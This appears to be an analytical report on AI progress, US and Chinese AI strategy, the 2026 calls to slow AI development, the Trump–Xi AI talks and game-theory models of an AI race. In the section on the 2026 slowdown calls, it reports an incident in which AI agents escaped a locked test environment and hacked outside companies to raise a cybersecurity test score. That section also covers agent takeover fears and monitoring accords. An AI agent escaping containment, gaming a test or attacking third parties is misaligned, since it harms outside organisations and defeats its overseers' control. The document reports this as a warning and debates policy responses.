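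If the terms are 0.4 and 0.5, their total is 0.9. The growth rate of efficiency then falls by about a fifth after a tenfold gain in efficiency, and it keeps falling toward zero. If better AI researchers raise the product from 0.5 to 0.7, the total is 1.1, and the growth rate rises by about a quarter after the same gain. A modest change in how useful AI is for research can therefore turn a slowdown into an acceleration. The acceleration may not last, because the elasticities fall if human judgement, data or experimental compute becomes a bottleneck.

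Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the condition holds if each additional point on Epoch AI's index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Using gains reported among AI engineers, they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents launched. At 16.6 points a year, 9% per point compounds to a fourfold gain in productivity each year, and 15% to a tenfold gain. The estimate is therefore well below the threshold, though they think the gain per point has been rising. They call the calculation back-of-the-envelope, and it relies on engineers' productivity, which may rise much faster than the rate of useful discoveries.

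Scale-dependent methods, whose advantage grows with compute, are a further difficulty for a software-only explosion. If most past algorithmic progress required more compute, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips should expect much less of it. Tom Davidson of Forethought replied to this argument in November 2026. Forethought compared a developer whose compute grew with the frontier with one that stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. By this rough estimate, the developer with fixed compute still made about half as much progress on a logarithmic scale.

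That would be a serious handicap but would not rule out an acceleration. AI researchers who more than doubled the rate of discovery could make up for it. The comparison may also be too pessimistic, because a laboratory that froze its compute today would be running models with about 100 million times as much compute as the developer stuck at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The laboratory could test and use new methods that help only in very large models, but it could run few tests at that size, and a large group of AI researchers would have to wait to run theirs.

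### Researchers that run on chips

AI researchers need chips themselves, so AI labour and compute are not separate inputs. dprkay notes that by mid-August 2026 an OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile of usage was using $7,500 of tokens a day, twice as much as five weeks earlier. That is about $2.7 million a year at list prices, though the tokens cost OpenAI less to produce.

When people do all the research, a laboratory with ten times the chips and the same staff produces about three times as much research if the elasticity is 1. If AI does all the research, ten times the chips can run ten times the experiments and ten times the AI researchers, so output in this production function rises tenfold whatever the elasticity is. The gain would be smaller in practice because teams working in parallel often find the same things, but automation should still make research depend more on compute.

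The events of 2026 therefore count against the compute claim as an explanation of when progress happens. OpenAI's supply of chips grew fourfold a year while its base models hardly improved, and their loss fell quickly only after OpenAI had solved problems in pretraining. Anthropic's progress sped up although its training compute grew no faster than before. Both laboratories still needed a lot of chips to benefit, so compute was one binding constraint among several.

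The claim that compute is the binding constraint looks stronger as an account of who will lead. If AI takes over research, American laboratories could use their larger supply of chips to build a growing lead in algorithms, as Anthropic's *2028* paper predicts. Public models show little sign of a growing lead yet, since the best Chinese ones were about three months behind in both July and December. But a three-month lag is a wider gap in capability when progress is faster, and the American laboratories' unreleased models may be further ahead.

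## America's AI Action Plan and China's AI Plus plan

The United States and China are racing to build superintelligence only if both want to build it first, and neither government names superintelligence, or even AGI, as a goal in its main AI plan. The White House published its plan in July 2025 under the heading "Winning the Race". A month later China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published AI Plus, which is mostly about getting people and businesses to use AI. American laboratories could still use their chips to pull further ahead, whatever the Chinese government wants.

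### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The clearest official call for a race to AGI is in the *2024 Report to Congress Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2024) by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on how trade with China affects national security. The commission's first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. It defined AGI as AI that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to what most people mean by superintelligence.

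The commission wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the secretary of defense to give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in American defence procurement. Suppliers must fill DX-rated orders before all others, so during a chip shortage the rating could matter more than funding.

All 12 commissioners voted for the report, but its findings give little reason to think China was racing to AGI. They describe China as developing AI for economic growth and for military uses such as drones and data processing, with "mixed success". They put the United States ahead in advanced chips, total compute and models, and mention no Chinese programme to build AGI. The commission argued that whichever country leads in key technologies will "tip the balance of power in its favor". If so, the United States should hurry even if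 no other country is trying to build AGI. At least one commissioner also had ties to the defence-technology industry: Jacob Helberg was a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a software company that works for the military.

The White House did not take up the proposal in its own plan eight months later. The plan's closest measure is much weaker. It would have the Defense Department sign agreements with cloud companies for priority access to computing in a national emergency.

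### What the White House wants to win

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens by declaring a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI and compares it to the space race. The comparison is poor. The United States won the race to the Moon on a particular day, but the White House defines the winner in AI as the country with "the largest AI ecosystem", which it says will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. An ecosystem can grow or shrink every year, so under this definition the loser could still catch up.

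The White House wants America to have "the most powerful AI systems in the world", but it gives at least as much weight to their use. It argues that the bottleneck to AI's full potential is "limited and slow adoption", especially in large organisations, and not necessarily the supply of models. Its remedies include test sites where companies can try AI under lighter rules, national standards for AI in health care and farming, and access to language models for every federal employee whose work could benefit.

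JPMorganChase says the US is betting on frontier capability and China on adoption at scale. That contrast describes American companies' spending better than the White House's plan, much of which resembles China's.

The White House calls advanced AI compute "essential to the AI era" and treats denying it to foreign adversaries as a matter of national security.

### Which measures follow from the race

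A good test of any measure in the plan is whether the administration would have wanted it without China. The plan is nonbinding, and according to *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*, a summary by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, it mirrors aims President Trump already had on manufacturing, deregulation, trade and content.

The White House wants to exempt many data-centre projects from environmental review, speed up permits for the rest and open federal land to construction. It cites China as a reason, saying that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly expanded its grid, and that "America's path to AI dominance depends on changing this troubling trend". The concern is reasonable, since American data centres do struggle to get power. But the White House would probably have loosened the rules for power stations even without the race.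 Trump had declared a national energy emergency on the first day of the new term, six months before the plan, and the White House also justifies the permits by rejecting "radical climate dogma". The race better explains why data centres were included, though the companies that build them wanted the same thing for commercial reasons.

Deregulation has even more causes. The plan tells agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder AI, and to consider withholding AI funds from states whose own rules could make the money less effective. It also orders a review of investigations that the Federal Trade Commission began under President Biden. The White House says this will "maintain global leadership", but Trump had already ordered deregulation across the whole government in January 2025. In the passage that the plan quotes from his Paris speech, Vice President Vance complains, without mentioning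 China, that heavy rules would favour established companies and paralyse a promising technology.

The race argument may have mattered more in Congress, where it could win over members who would otherwise have supported regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects examples from both parties. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" without European-style rules. Senator Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, said in 2023 that innovation "must be our north star". The paper argues that fear of losing has led politicians to sacrifice regulation at home.

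AI companies gained from the plan, whatever its motive. Axios (2025) wrote that it lets industry move as fast as it wants, "all in the name of global competition". The White House collected the industry's praise in *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), where Nvidia's Jensen Huang calls Trump America's "unique advantage". This praise proves only that the companies liked the plan, although many of its measures would be worth a lot of money to them.

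The measures on chip exports follow most directly from rivalry with China. The White House wants to sell allies complete packages of American chips, models and software so that they do not become dependent on a rival's technology. To limit adversaries' access to chips, it wants chips that can report their location, more inspections abroad and new controls on the components of chipmaking machines.

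Revenue, Nvidia's lobbying and the trade truce with Beijing all explain the administration's decisions to let the company sell H20 and H200 chips to China better than the race argument does.

| Measure | Reason based on the race | Other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Faster permits for data centres and power | China's grid is growing faster | Trump's energy policy, companies' need for power |
| Fewer rules for AI companies | Rules would slow American companies down | General deregulation, industry profit |
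| Exports of AI packages to allies | Allies might otherwise buy from rivals | Sales for American companies |
| Tighter chip controls | Compute helps adversaries' economies and armed forces | Military security, with or without a race |
| H20 and H200 sales to China (not in the plan) | Huang's claim that sales hold back Chinese chipmakers | Revenue, lobbying, trade bargaining |
| Government purchases of "objective" models | None | Domestic politics |

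Officials in the Biden administration may have been more single-minded. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes journalists who summarized their private conversations with Biden's senior staff by writing that every move was "calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". That summary fits what the administration did, since Biden's officials introduced the chip controls and did not trade them for revenue. But the phrase could refer to many things short of superintelligence.

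### AI Plus and its targets

The Chinese plan has more precise goals. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. Its targets for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents are above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. By 2035, China should have fully entered an "intelligent economy and smart society".

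The State Council does not specify whether 70% is a share of people, companies or devices. It counts AI phones, computers, cars and home appliances among the devices, which could make the first target easy to reach, even for a country that has built no frontier models. If people replace their phones every three years and every new phone has AI features, 70% of phones will have them after about 25 months.

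Later plans have kept this emphasis. The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for AI Plus to be carried out in full, according to People's Daily Online's *'AI Plus' shapes a new form of intelligent economy* (2026), and the government's 2026 work report added the goal of an intelligent economy. A plan for factories, which CSET translated as *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, provides for 1,000 model enterprises. Xinhua's *China looks to AI to sharpen software sector's competitive edge* (2026) reports that the industry ministry published a plan for the software industry in September 2026. The plan's goals for 2028 include AI development platforms at more than 20,000 large software companies and 100 flagship uses of AI agents, according to ChinaTechNews' *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026).

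The Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council jointly issued the most authoritative of these documents on 9 October 2026. Yicai's *中共中央、国务院：全面实施“人工智能+”行动* (2026) reports that the document orders the full implementation of AI Plus, with cars, phones and humanoid robots as examples. It also calls for breakthroughs in basic theory and core technology and for a better supply of compute, algorithms and data.

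In AI Plus, the State Council similarly calls for research on new model architectures and more efficient training, for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, and for young researchers who explore AI's "uncharted territories". The South China Morning Post observed that the plan stops short of pursuing AGI but that its emphasis on foundational capabilities suggests ambitions well beyond immediate applications. A country would need all of these things whether it wanted to build superintelligence or to run its factories and hospitals on domestic models, so they are weak evidence of either aim.

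### Do China's laboratories and officials want superintelligence?

Some Chinese laboratory leaders do talk about AGI, including Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Eddie Wu of Alibaba, whose companies can both build models near the frontier. The idea also has some official standing. Zhu Songchun directs the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and sits on the national committee of the government's main advisory body. Yet when Zhu hosted a programme for the *People's Daily* in 2026, the subject was AI Plus and how AI was spreading through the economy, according to People's Daily Online.

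Beijing also appears to regard AI as strategically important. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Reuters report that China told leading AI figures to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. It also cites the state-owned Bank of China's announcement of one trillion yuan (about $140 billion) in investment. But a government that wanted AI only for factories and the army would also protect its experts and finance the industry.

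Kyle Chan, who wrote the Brookings article on China's several AI races, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that will strengthen many industries at once, and are not aiming at AGI. In his published testimony, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), he says China competes instead on efficiency, adoption and physical products because its companies lack chips and capital and because its government prefers those goals.

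The spending figures support the first reason. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, or $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of $162 billion each. Alibaba is one of the largest AI investors in China, so a leading American company plans to spend about nine times as much as a leading Chinese one. That ratio is close to most estimates of the gap in compute.

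The Chinese state has not made up the difference. Chan mentions a new $138 billion national venture capital fund with humanoid robots and other "embodied AI" as a key target. If the government spent the whole fund on AI in one year, that would be about a fifth of what the four American companies plan to spend in 2026. A government determined to reach superintelligence first would probably have found more money for training, although the supply of chips would have limited what that money could buy.

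Chan reports some success in the races China has chosen. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. The robot maker Unitree said it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. But American companies still lead in self-driving cars. In *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, the Washington think tank CSIS also doubts that China is ahead in adoption, because surveys comparing the two countries contradict one another.

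Chan does use the phrase "Manhattan Project-like" about China, but to describe its effort to make its own chips. In its current five-year plan, China promises "extraordinary measures" to get around American export controls. Beijing's reluctance to buy Nvidia's chips, which is also evidence against the race claim, probably served the chipmaking effort.

This evidence is circumstantial. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes that policy debates in Beijing are closed, so scholars must infer intentions from public messages and successive versions of rules. The State Council addressed AI Plus to provincial governments and ministries, and a secret AGI project would probably not appear in their instructions. Still, published targets, state spending and the refusal of foreign chips all suggest that the government's priority is wide use. Statements from Chinese laboratories show only that some companies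 have a further goal, which the government tolerates and partly funds.

### How quickly could Beijing change course?

The usual reply to Chan is that priorities can change faster than any plan suggests, and Chan's own account gives this some support. If Chinese companies compete on efficiency because they lack chips, they might compete at the frontier once they have enough. Beijing has also changed its priorities before. It had wanted a leading chip industry since 2014, but according to Chan, American controls in the first Trump administration and in 2022 "sent shockwaves" through the party and made self-sufficiency an urgent goal.

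If Beijing changed its mind, compute would limit what it could achieve. Had it gathered all of the country's roughly 2 million H100-equivalents into one project at the end of 2025, the project's nominal compute might have matched OpenAI's total. But many of the chips were in small lots, and Huawei's chips are hard to combine with Nvidia's in one training run.

The project would also have left no domestic chips for anyone else. Alibaba, DeepSeek and every other Chinese company would have had to stop using them to serve users, and AI agents cannot reach 70% or 90% adoption without compute to run on. A more realistic project might take half the chips, giving it half of OpenAI's compute while still doing great damage to AI Plus. China's two possible aims will therefore compete for the same chips until its factories make many more.

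Outsiders would probably see a change of course within months. Beijing might stop discouraging purchases of Nvidia's chips, move compute from several companies to one site, or set targets for what models can do instead of how many people use them. In 2026 it did roughly the opposite. Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026) describes an international plan that calls for broader sharing of open-source AI and more inclusive computing services for other countries.

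Beijing would have the strongest reason to change course if it believed that Washington was about to get superintelligence and use it against China. American officials' statements about a race could therefore affect whether a race takes place.

### One model, four descriptions

Liu and Widder studied how people talked about DeepSeek in the months after it released R1. They compared US government texts, Chinese state media, and posts on Reddit and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. They focused on three common stories about AI, which concern sovereignty, scale and openness. People attach each story to a physical thing, such as a chip, a data centre or a file of model weights.

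DeepSeek's Nvidia H800 chips meant something different in each source.

| | Official texts or state media | Online public |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A control point with leaks | A reason to worry about Nvidia's shares |
| China | Proof that the American blockade had failed | A sign that China still depended on Nvidia's software |

A House committee accused Nvidia of designing chips to get around the export rules and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. The state news site Xinhuanet saw the same chips as evidence that controls could not hold China back and only forced its companies to innovate. On Zhihu, engineers who cheered DeepSeek also pointed out that it still relied on Nvidia's CUDA. Reddit users discussed Nvidia's share price after the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day.

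Liu and Widder conclude that talk of a race reinforces itself. Officials use it to justify spending, restrictions and new institutions, and then cite the results as proof that a race is under way. Export controls, for example, led Nvidia to make weaker chips for China. A Chinese laboratory did well with those chips, and American officials took its success as a reason for more controls.

Investors and governments believed that more compute makes AI more capable, so they paid for data centres, which then seemed to confirm the belief. R1 might have weakened that belief, because it appeared to need much less compute than its rivals. American officials instead decided that efficient Chinese models made building data centres more urgent.

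The study is good evidence of how officials justify policy. If R1 had been a bad model, the same officials could have said that the controls were working and should be stricter. Since they could use either result to support the controls, events were not really testing the policy. The comparison with Reddit and Zhihu also shows that people could follow the news closely without seeing it as a contest between nations.

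It is weaker evidence that talk of a race caused the spending. Showing that would require a case in which spending changed because officials talked about a race much more or much less. American companies had ordinary commercial reasons to build data centres, and by 2026 they had more customers than they could serve. Officials who wanted more compute after R1 could also have been right, since cheaper training did not reduce the demand for chips.

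The sources have limits too. A congressional committee and a state news agency do different jobs, so part of the contrast between them has nothing to do with AI. Xinhuanet publishes what the party wants people to read, which may differ from what its leaders privately plan. Reddit and Zhihu users choose to take part and are probably more interested in technology than most people. The label for each of the four sources summarizes only its dominant view.

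### Can talk of a race create one?

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a stronger version of the argument, which is that the race between the two countries began as "a fiction" and in important respects remains one. By this account, almost only Westerners promote the idea, often to justify policies that benefit AI companies, and the real race to AGI is among companies based mainly in the United States.

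The evidence on the Chinese government's aims supports much of this. But "fiction" is too strong a word for a contest that includes DeepSeek and Moonshot. Whatever the State Council's targets are, their researchers want to catch up with the American laboratories and have come within months of doing so.

Chips are a better example of talk and policy producing a real contest. After the American restrictions, Chinese companies took much of their home market from Nvidia. According to Chan, they supplied nearly 41% of the country's AI chips in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held at least 90% of the market before 2023. Washington can now cite that progress as a reason for tighter controls on chipmaking tools. But the American restrictions accelerated this contest rather than starting it, and a country could win it without ever trying to build superintelligence.

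Other cases suggest that race talk does not drive policy by itself. The commission called for a Manhattan Project, but the White House's plan did not include one. The administration declared a race for global dominance, then approved the sale of powerful chips to China.

The danger is greater if each government judges the other by its most alarming documents. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that both countries have a vital interest in averting a race to superintelligence. A Chinese official who read the commission's proposal could reasonably conclude that the United States had already begun one, and an American official who read only AI Plus's lines about very large computing clusters could conclude the same about China.

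## The 2026 calls to slow down and the Trump–Xi talks

The second half of 2026 was a good test of whether rivalry prevents either the United States or China from accepting limits on AI that the other might ignore. Employees and chief executives of American AI companies called for a slowdown, and President Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI at two meetings. The presidents did not agree to slow AI development, but they did agree to talk, to tell each other about AI incidents and, by one American official's account, to keep humans involved in major military actions.

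### A letter and two essays

On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its model training after the incident. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

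A week later, 1,134 employees of leading American AI companies signed a public letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. By the time Willison wrote about it, 1,324 people had signed, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. As Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that competition puts every company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

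Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and called for a slowdown. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, he wrote, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI incident, and worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. His plan had three steps:

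1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the same continuous access as its employees. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

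Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Pachocki had already written that no laboratory could responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Karpf doubts that the industry should regulate itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. A slowdown could protect Anthropic's position, but that does not explain the support from Altman and Musk, whose companies were behind. Praising an essay, however, required little of them.

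In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law based on the plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself. One limit would be a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

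### The White House Accord

Trump answered Amodei's September essay by posting that whoever wins AI wins (Leavy, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*). Two weeks later, on 29 September, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Under the accord's four layers of control, a company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have independent board members oversee all of this (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

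The accord created no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. None of its four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility". The signatories agreed that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

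The administration had been stricter with particular models earlier in the year. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because of officials' concerns about the model. These delays are better evidence of restraint than the accord, because American companies lost time and sales while Chinese laboratories were free to continue. But they held up releases rather than training, and the companies could keep using the models to develop better ones.

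### What Trump and Xi put in writing

Plans for official AI talks became public in July. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and they expected Washington to tighten its controls on Chinese AI anyway. Rivals hesitate to propose restraint partly because the other side may take the proposal as a sign of weakness.

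Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The next day, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed the results in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The seventh item sets up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next exchange in the dialogue is planned for November. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

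The White House published its own fact sheet with much the same terms. According to the fact sheet, both sides agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese list still calls it AI. It is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs, but cites analysts who thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

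The results of the next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, are harder to establish. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. The administration uses that word for all AI, so they may have been discussing any AI topic. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports that the summit produced no new agreement on advanced technology.

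Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the understanding on military AI in a television interview, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". A drone that chooses its own targets might break the first rule but not the second. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

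| Point | Meeting | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | September | Written summaries from both governments |
| Channel for AI incidents | September | Written summaries from both governments |
| Memorandum on military crises | September | Written promise to conclude one |
| "Minimum guardrails" | November | Press report |
| Humans in military decisions | November | Bessent's interview |

Trump's clearest refusal was over chips. Bessent said Trump had taken a "very firm line", so the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department had also restricted offshore chip rental. Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and American laboratories needed to keep their lead. The two governments agreed on measures that would not slow either down, and the United States gave up none of its advantage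 in compute.

### Two games

Game theory offers two explanations for why two countries might race even if both would prefer not to. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, each side would hold back if it could be sure the other would too. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, while any of them can leave to catch a hare alone.

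Both games can come from the same simple model. Suppose each country values a catastrophe at 0, winning the race safely at 100, losing to a rival who builds AI safely at 20, and both holding back at 70. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 60 if there is no catastrophe. Suppose also that the chance of catastrophe is 5% if one country races and 10% if both do. Each cell gives the American payoff first.

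| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 70, 70 | 19, 95 |
| US races | 95, 19 | 54, 54 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 95 by racing and 70 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 54 by racing and 19 by holding back. The United States therefore races in either case, and so does China. Each ends up with 54, although each would have had 70 if both had held back.

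The second table keeps the same values but raises the chance of catastrophe to 40% if one country races and 50% if both do.

| Stag hunt | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 70, 70 | 12, 60 |
| US races | 60, 12 | 30, 30 |

Now neither country gains by racing alone, because 60 is less than 70. But if one expects the other to race, it should race too, since 30 is better than 12. A country should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 64% likely to do the same. A promise may not provide that much confidence, but inspections might. If the danger rises further, to 60% with one country racing and 70% with both, the confidence needed falls to 25%.

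### Beliefs about danger and advantage

In this model, racing alone is tempting as long as the chance of catastrophe, *q*, satisfies:

$$q < 1 - \frac{\text{value of mutual restraint}}{\text{value of winning safely}}$$

If restraint is worth 70 and winning is worth 100, the threshold is 30%. If winning is worth only 80, because others soon catch up, the threshold falls to 12.5%. If winning is worth 140, because the lead becomes permanent, the threshold rises to 50%. People who expect a decisive advantage therefore need to see much more danger before they prefer restraint.

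*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a government should be more afraid of racing if it believes superintelligence would let one country dominate the others. A rival about to lose would have reason to attack first. A hurried project would be more likely to lose control of its AI, and a government that succeeded might use its power against its own citizens. The paper argues that the United States and China face a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, and should look for ways to verify cooperation.

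The argument works only if both governments see these dangers. If Washington puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% and Beijing puts it at 40%, Washington will race whatever Beijing does, and Beijing's best response is to race too. Trump's post about winning, his rejection of new safety rules and the weak terms of the accord all suggest that he expects large gains from winning and sees only modest danger. Amodei also expects large gains but thinks the danger is large, which may be why he wants both to slow down and to keep the chip controls.

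Astral Codex Ten argues that most Chinese decision-makers do not really believe in superintelligence or recursive self-improvement, since they would otherwise be far more worried about American models one or two years ahead of their own. The targets in AI Plus fit this view. A government with those beliefs would have little reason to race to superintelligence or to sign a treaty against it, especially if the treaty kept China behind.

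A lead in compute also changes the game by making the two countries' chances unequal. If the United States has an 80% chance of winning, roughly the odds that speakers gave at the AGI-Next meeting in Beijing, a race is worth 84 to it before accounting for the risk of catastrophe. A 10% chance of catastrophe lowers that to about 76, still more than the 70 from mutual restraint. Washington would then prefer the race even to an agreement that China was certain to keep. It would prefer the agreement only if it thought the chance of catastrophe in a race was about 17% or more.

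### What a lead can buy

In principle, the leader can also use its advantage to be more careful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman worked out how much in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values a disaster at 0, its own safe win at 1, and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams.

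Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader's capability is higher by Δ. To win, the follower must choose a level of safety more than Δ below the leader's, so winning is worth at most *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower will not try to win as long as the second amount is at least as large as the first, which gives the highest level of safety the leader can afford:

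$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

The safety level can't exceed 1. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity is 0.5, the chance falls to 60%. If the lead is also 0.5, the leader chooses full safety. A bigger lead or less enmity can therefore make the race safer.

How long a laboratory can slow down without being overtaken depends on its lead over its nearest rival, which for an American laboratory is usually another American one. If OpenAI is a few weeks behind Anthropic, Anthropic cannot use a nine-month lead over China for safety work without letting OpenAI pass it. American laboratories could use the national lead only by slowing down together, as in Amodei's second step. The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly about safety standards, which might make that coordination easier later.

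Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger can increase as teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities. A team that knows its lead is small has more reason to cut safety precautions than one that does not know where it stands. The incident channel and any future inspections could therefore increase the danger if they revealed how capable each side's models were. They would be more useful if they showed what precautions the other side was taking.

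### Do safety measures cost the lead?

Leavy argues that Amodei's plan would hurt the United States by discouraging American open-weight models, when China's Qwen had already been downloaded three billion times in six months, and by delaying superintelligence. The first objection is sound, since nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, but the leading American laboratories keep their best models closed anyway. How serious the second objection is depends on how long the safety measures take.

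Most safety measures that legislators have considered would add little to the cost of training. In 2025 Astral Codex Ten estimated that the main American bills would add about 1%, and that the next round of proposals might add another 1%. Together these would reduce a tenfold compute advantage to about 9.8-fold. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as in the earlier estimate of China's lag, the American lead would shrink by about three days. Even if safety work used a tenth of all training compute, the lead would shrink by only two weeks.

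Selling chips to China could shrink the American lead far more than safety rules would. Astral Codex Ten cites a projection for 2026 in which large sales of advanced chips reduced the American advantage in newly added compute from at least tenfold to about twofold. If that ratio lasted, the expected lead would shrink from ten months to three. Actual sales were much smaller. Still, an official who opposes safety rules because of China but supports chip sales is worried about the smaller loss. Some safety rules may even protect the lead, because a data centre secure enough to contain a dangerous model is also harder for foreign spies to break into.

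Amodei's proposed wait is a bigger sacrifice. Suppose an American laboratory would otherwise produce a much stronger model every six months and makes no progress during a 90-day wait. Each generation then takes nine months, so progress slows by a third. A Chinese laboratory that kept up the original pace would close a nine-month gap in 27 months and a three-month gap in nine. In practice the lead would shrink more slowly, since the American laboratory could continue its research with the older model, and a Chinese laboratory that learns from American models would slow down too.

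The wait is acceptable if the actual American lead is nine months but risky if it is three. Amodei would limit a slowdown to the length of that lead, but this limit is hard to apply because nobody outside the laboratories knows exactly how long the lead is.

### Whether chips could make an agreement verifiable

A treaty on AI would be easier to verify than one on ideas, because training a frontier model takes many chips and a lot of electricity. Few companies can make those chips, and outsiders can estimate the size of a data centre, as Epoch AI did for Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia. Astral Codex Ten adds that tags reporting a chip's location and use, which some safety advocates want, would help stop smuggling and monitor a future pause.

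Inspectors could probably rule out a secret training run as large as Grok 4's, but not one as small as Kimi K3's. Training Grok 4 took as much compute as 80,000 H200s could supply in about six months. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP, near the low end of the estimates for Kimi K3, would need only about 1,600 H200s for the same period. Those chips would use roughly 3 megawatts, less than many ordinary data centres, and would amount to about 0.25% of the chips that smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the compute needed for a given capability also falls to a ninth in two years.

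American chip controls both help and hinder verification. They keep China's total compute small, which leaves inspectors less to count. But they also push Chinese laboratories towards smuggled chips, which their owners hide, and Huawei chips, which carry no American tags. The United States would need China's help to count those chips, and China has little reason to give it while the United States is trying to reduce their number. Amodei's third step combines safety cooperation with China and "holding the line on export controls", so China would have to open its data centres to a country that was still limiting which chips China could put in them.

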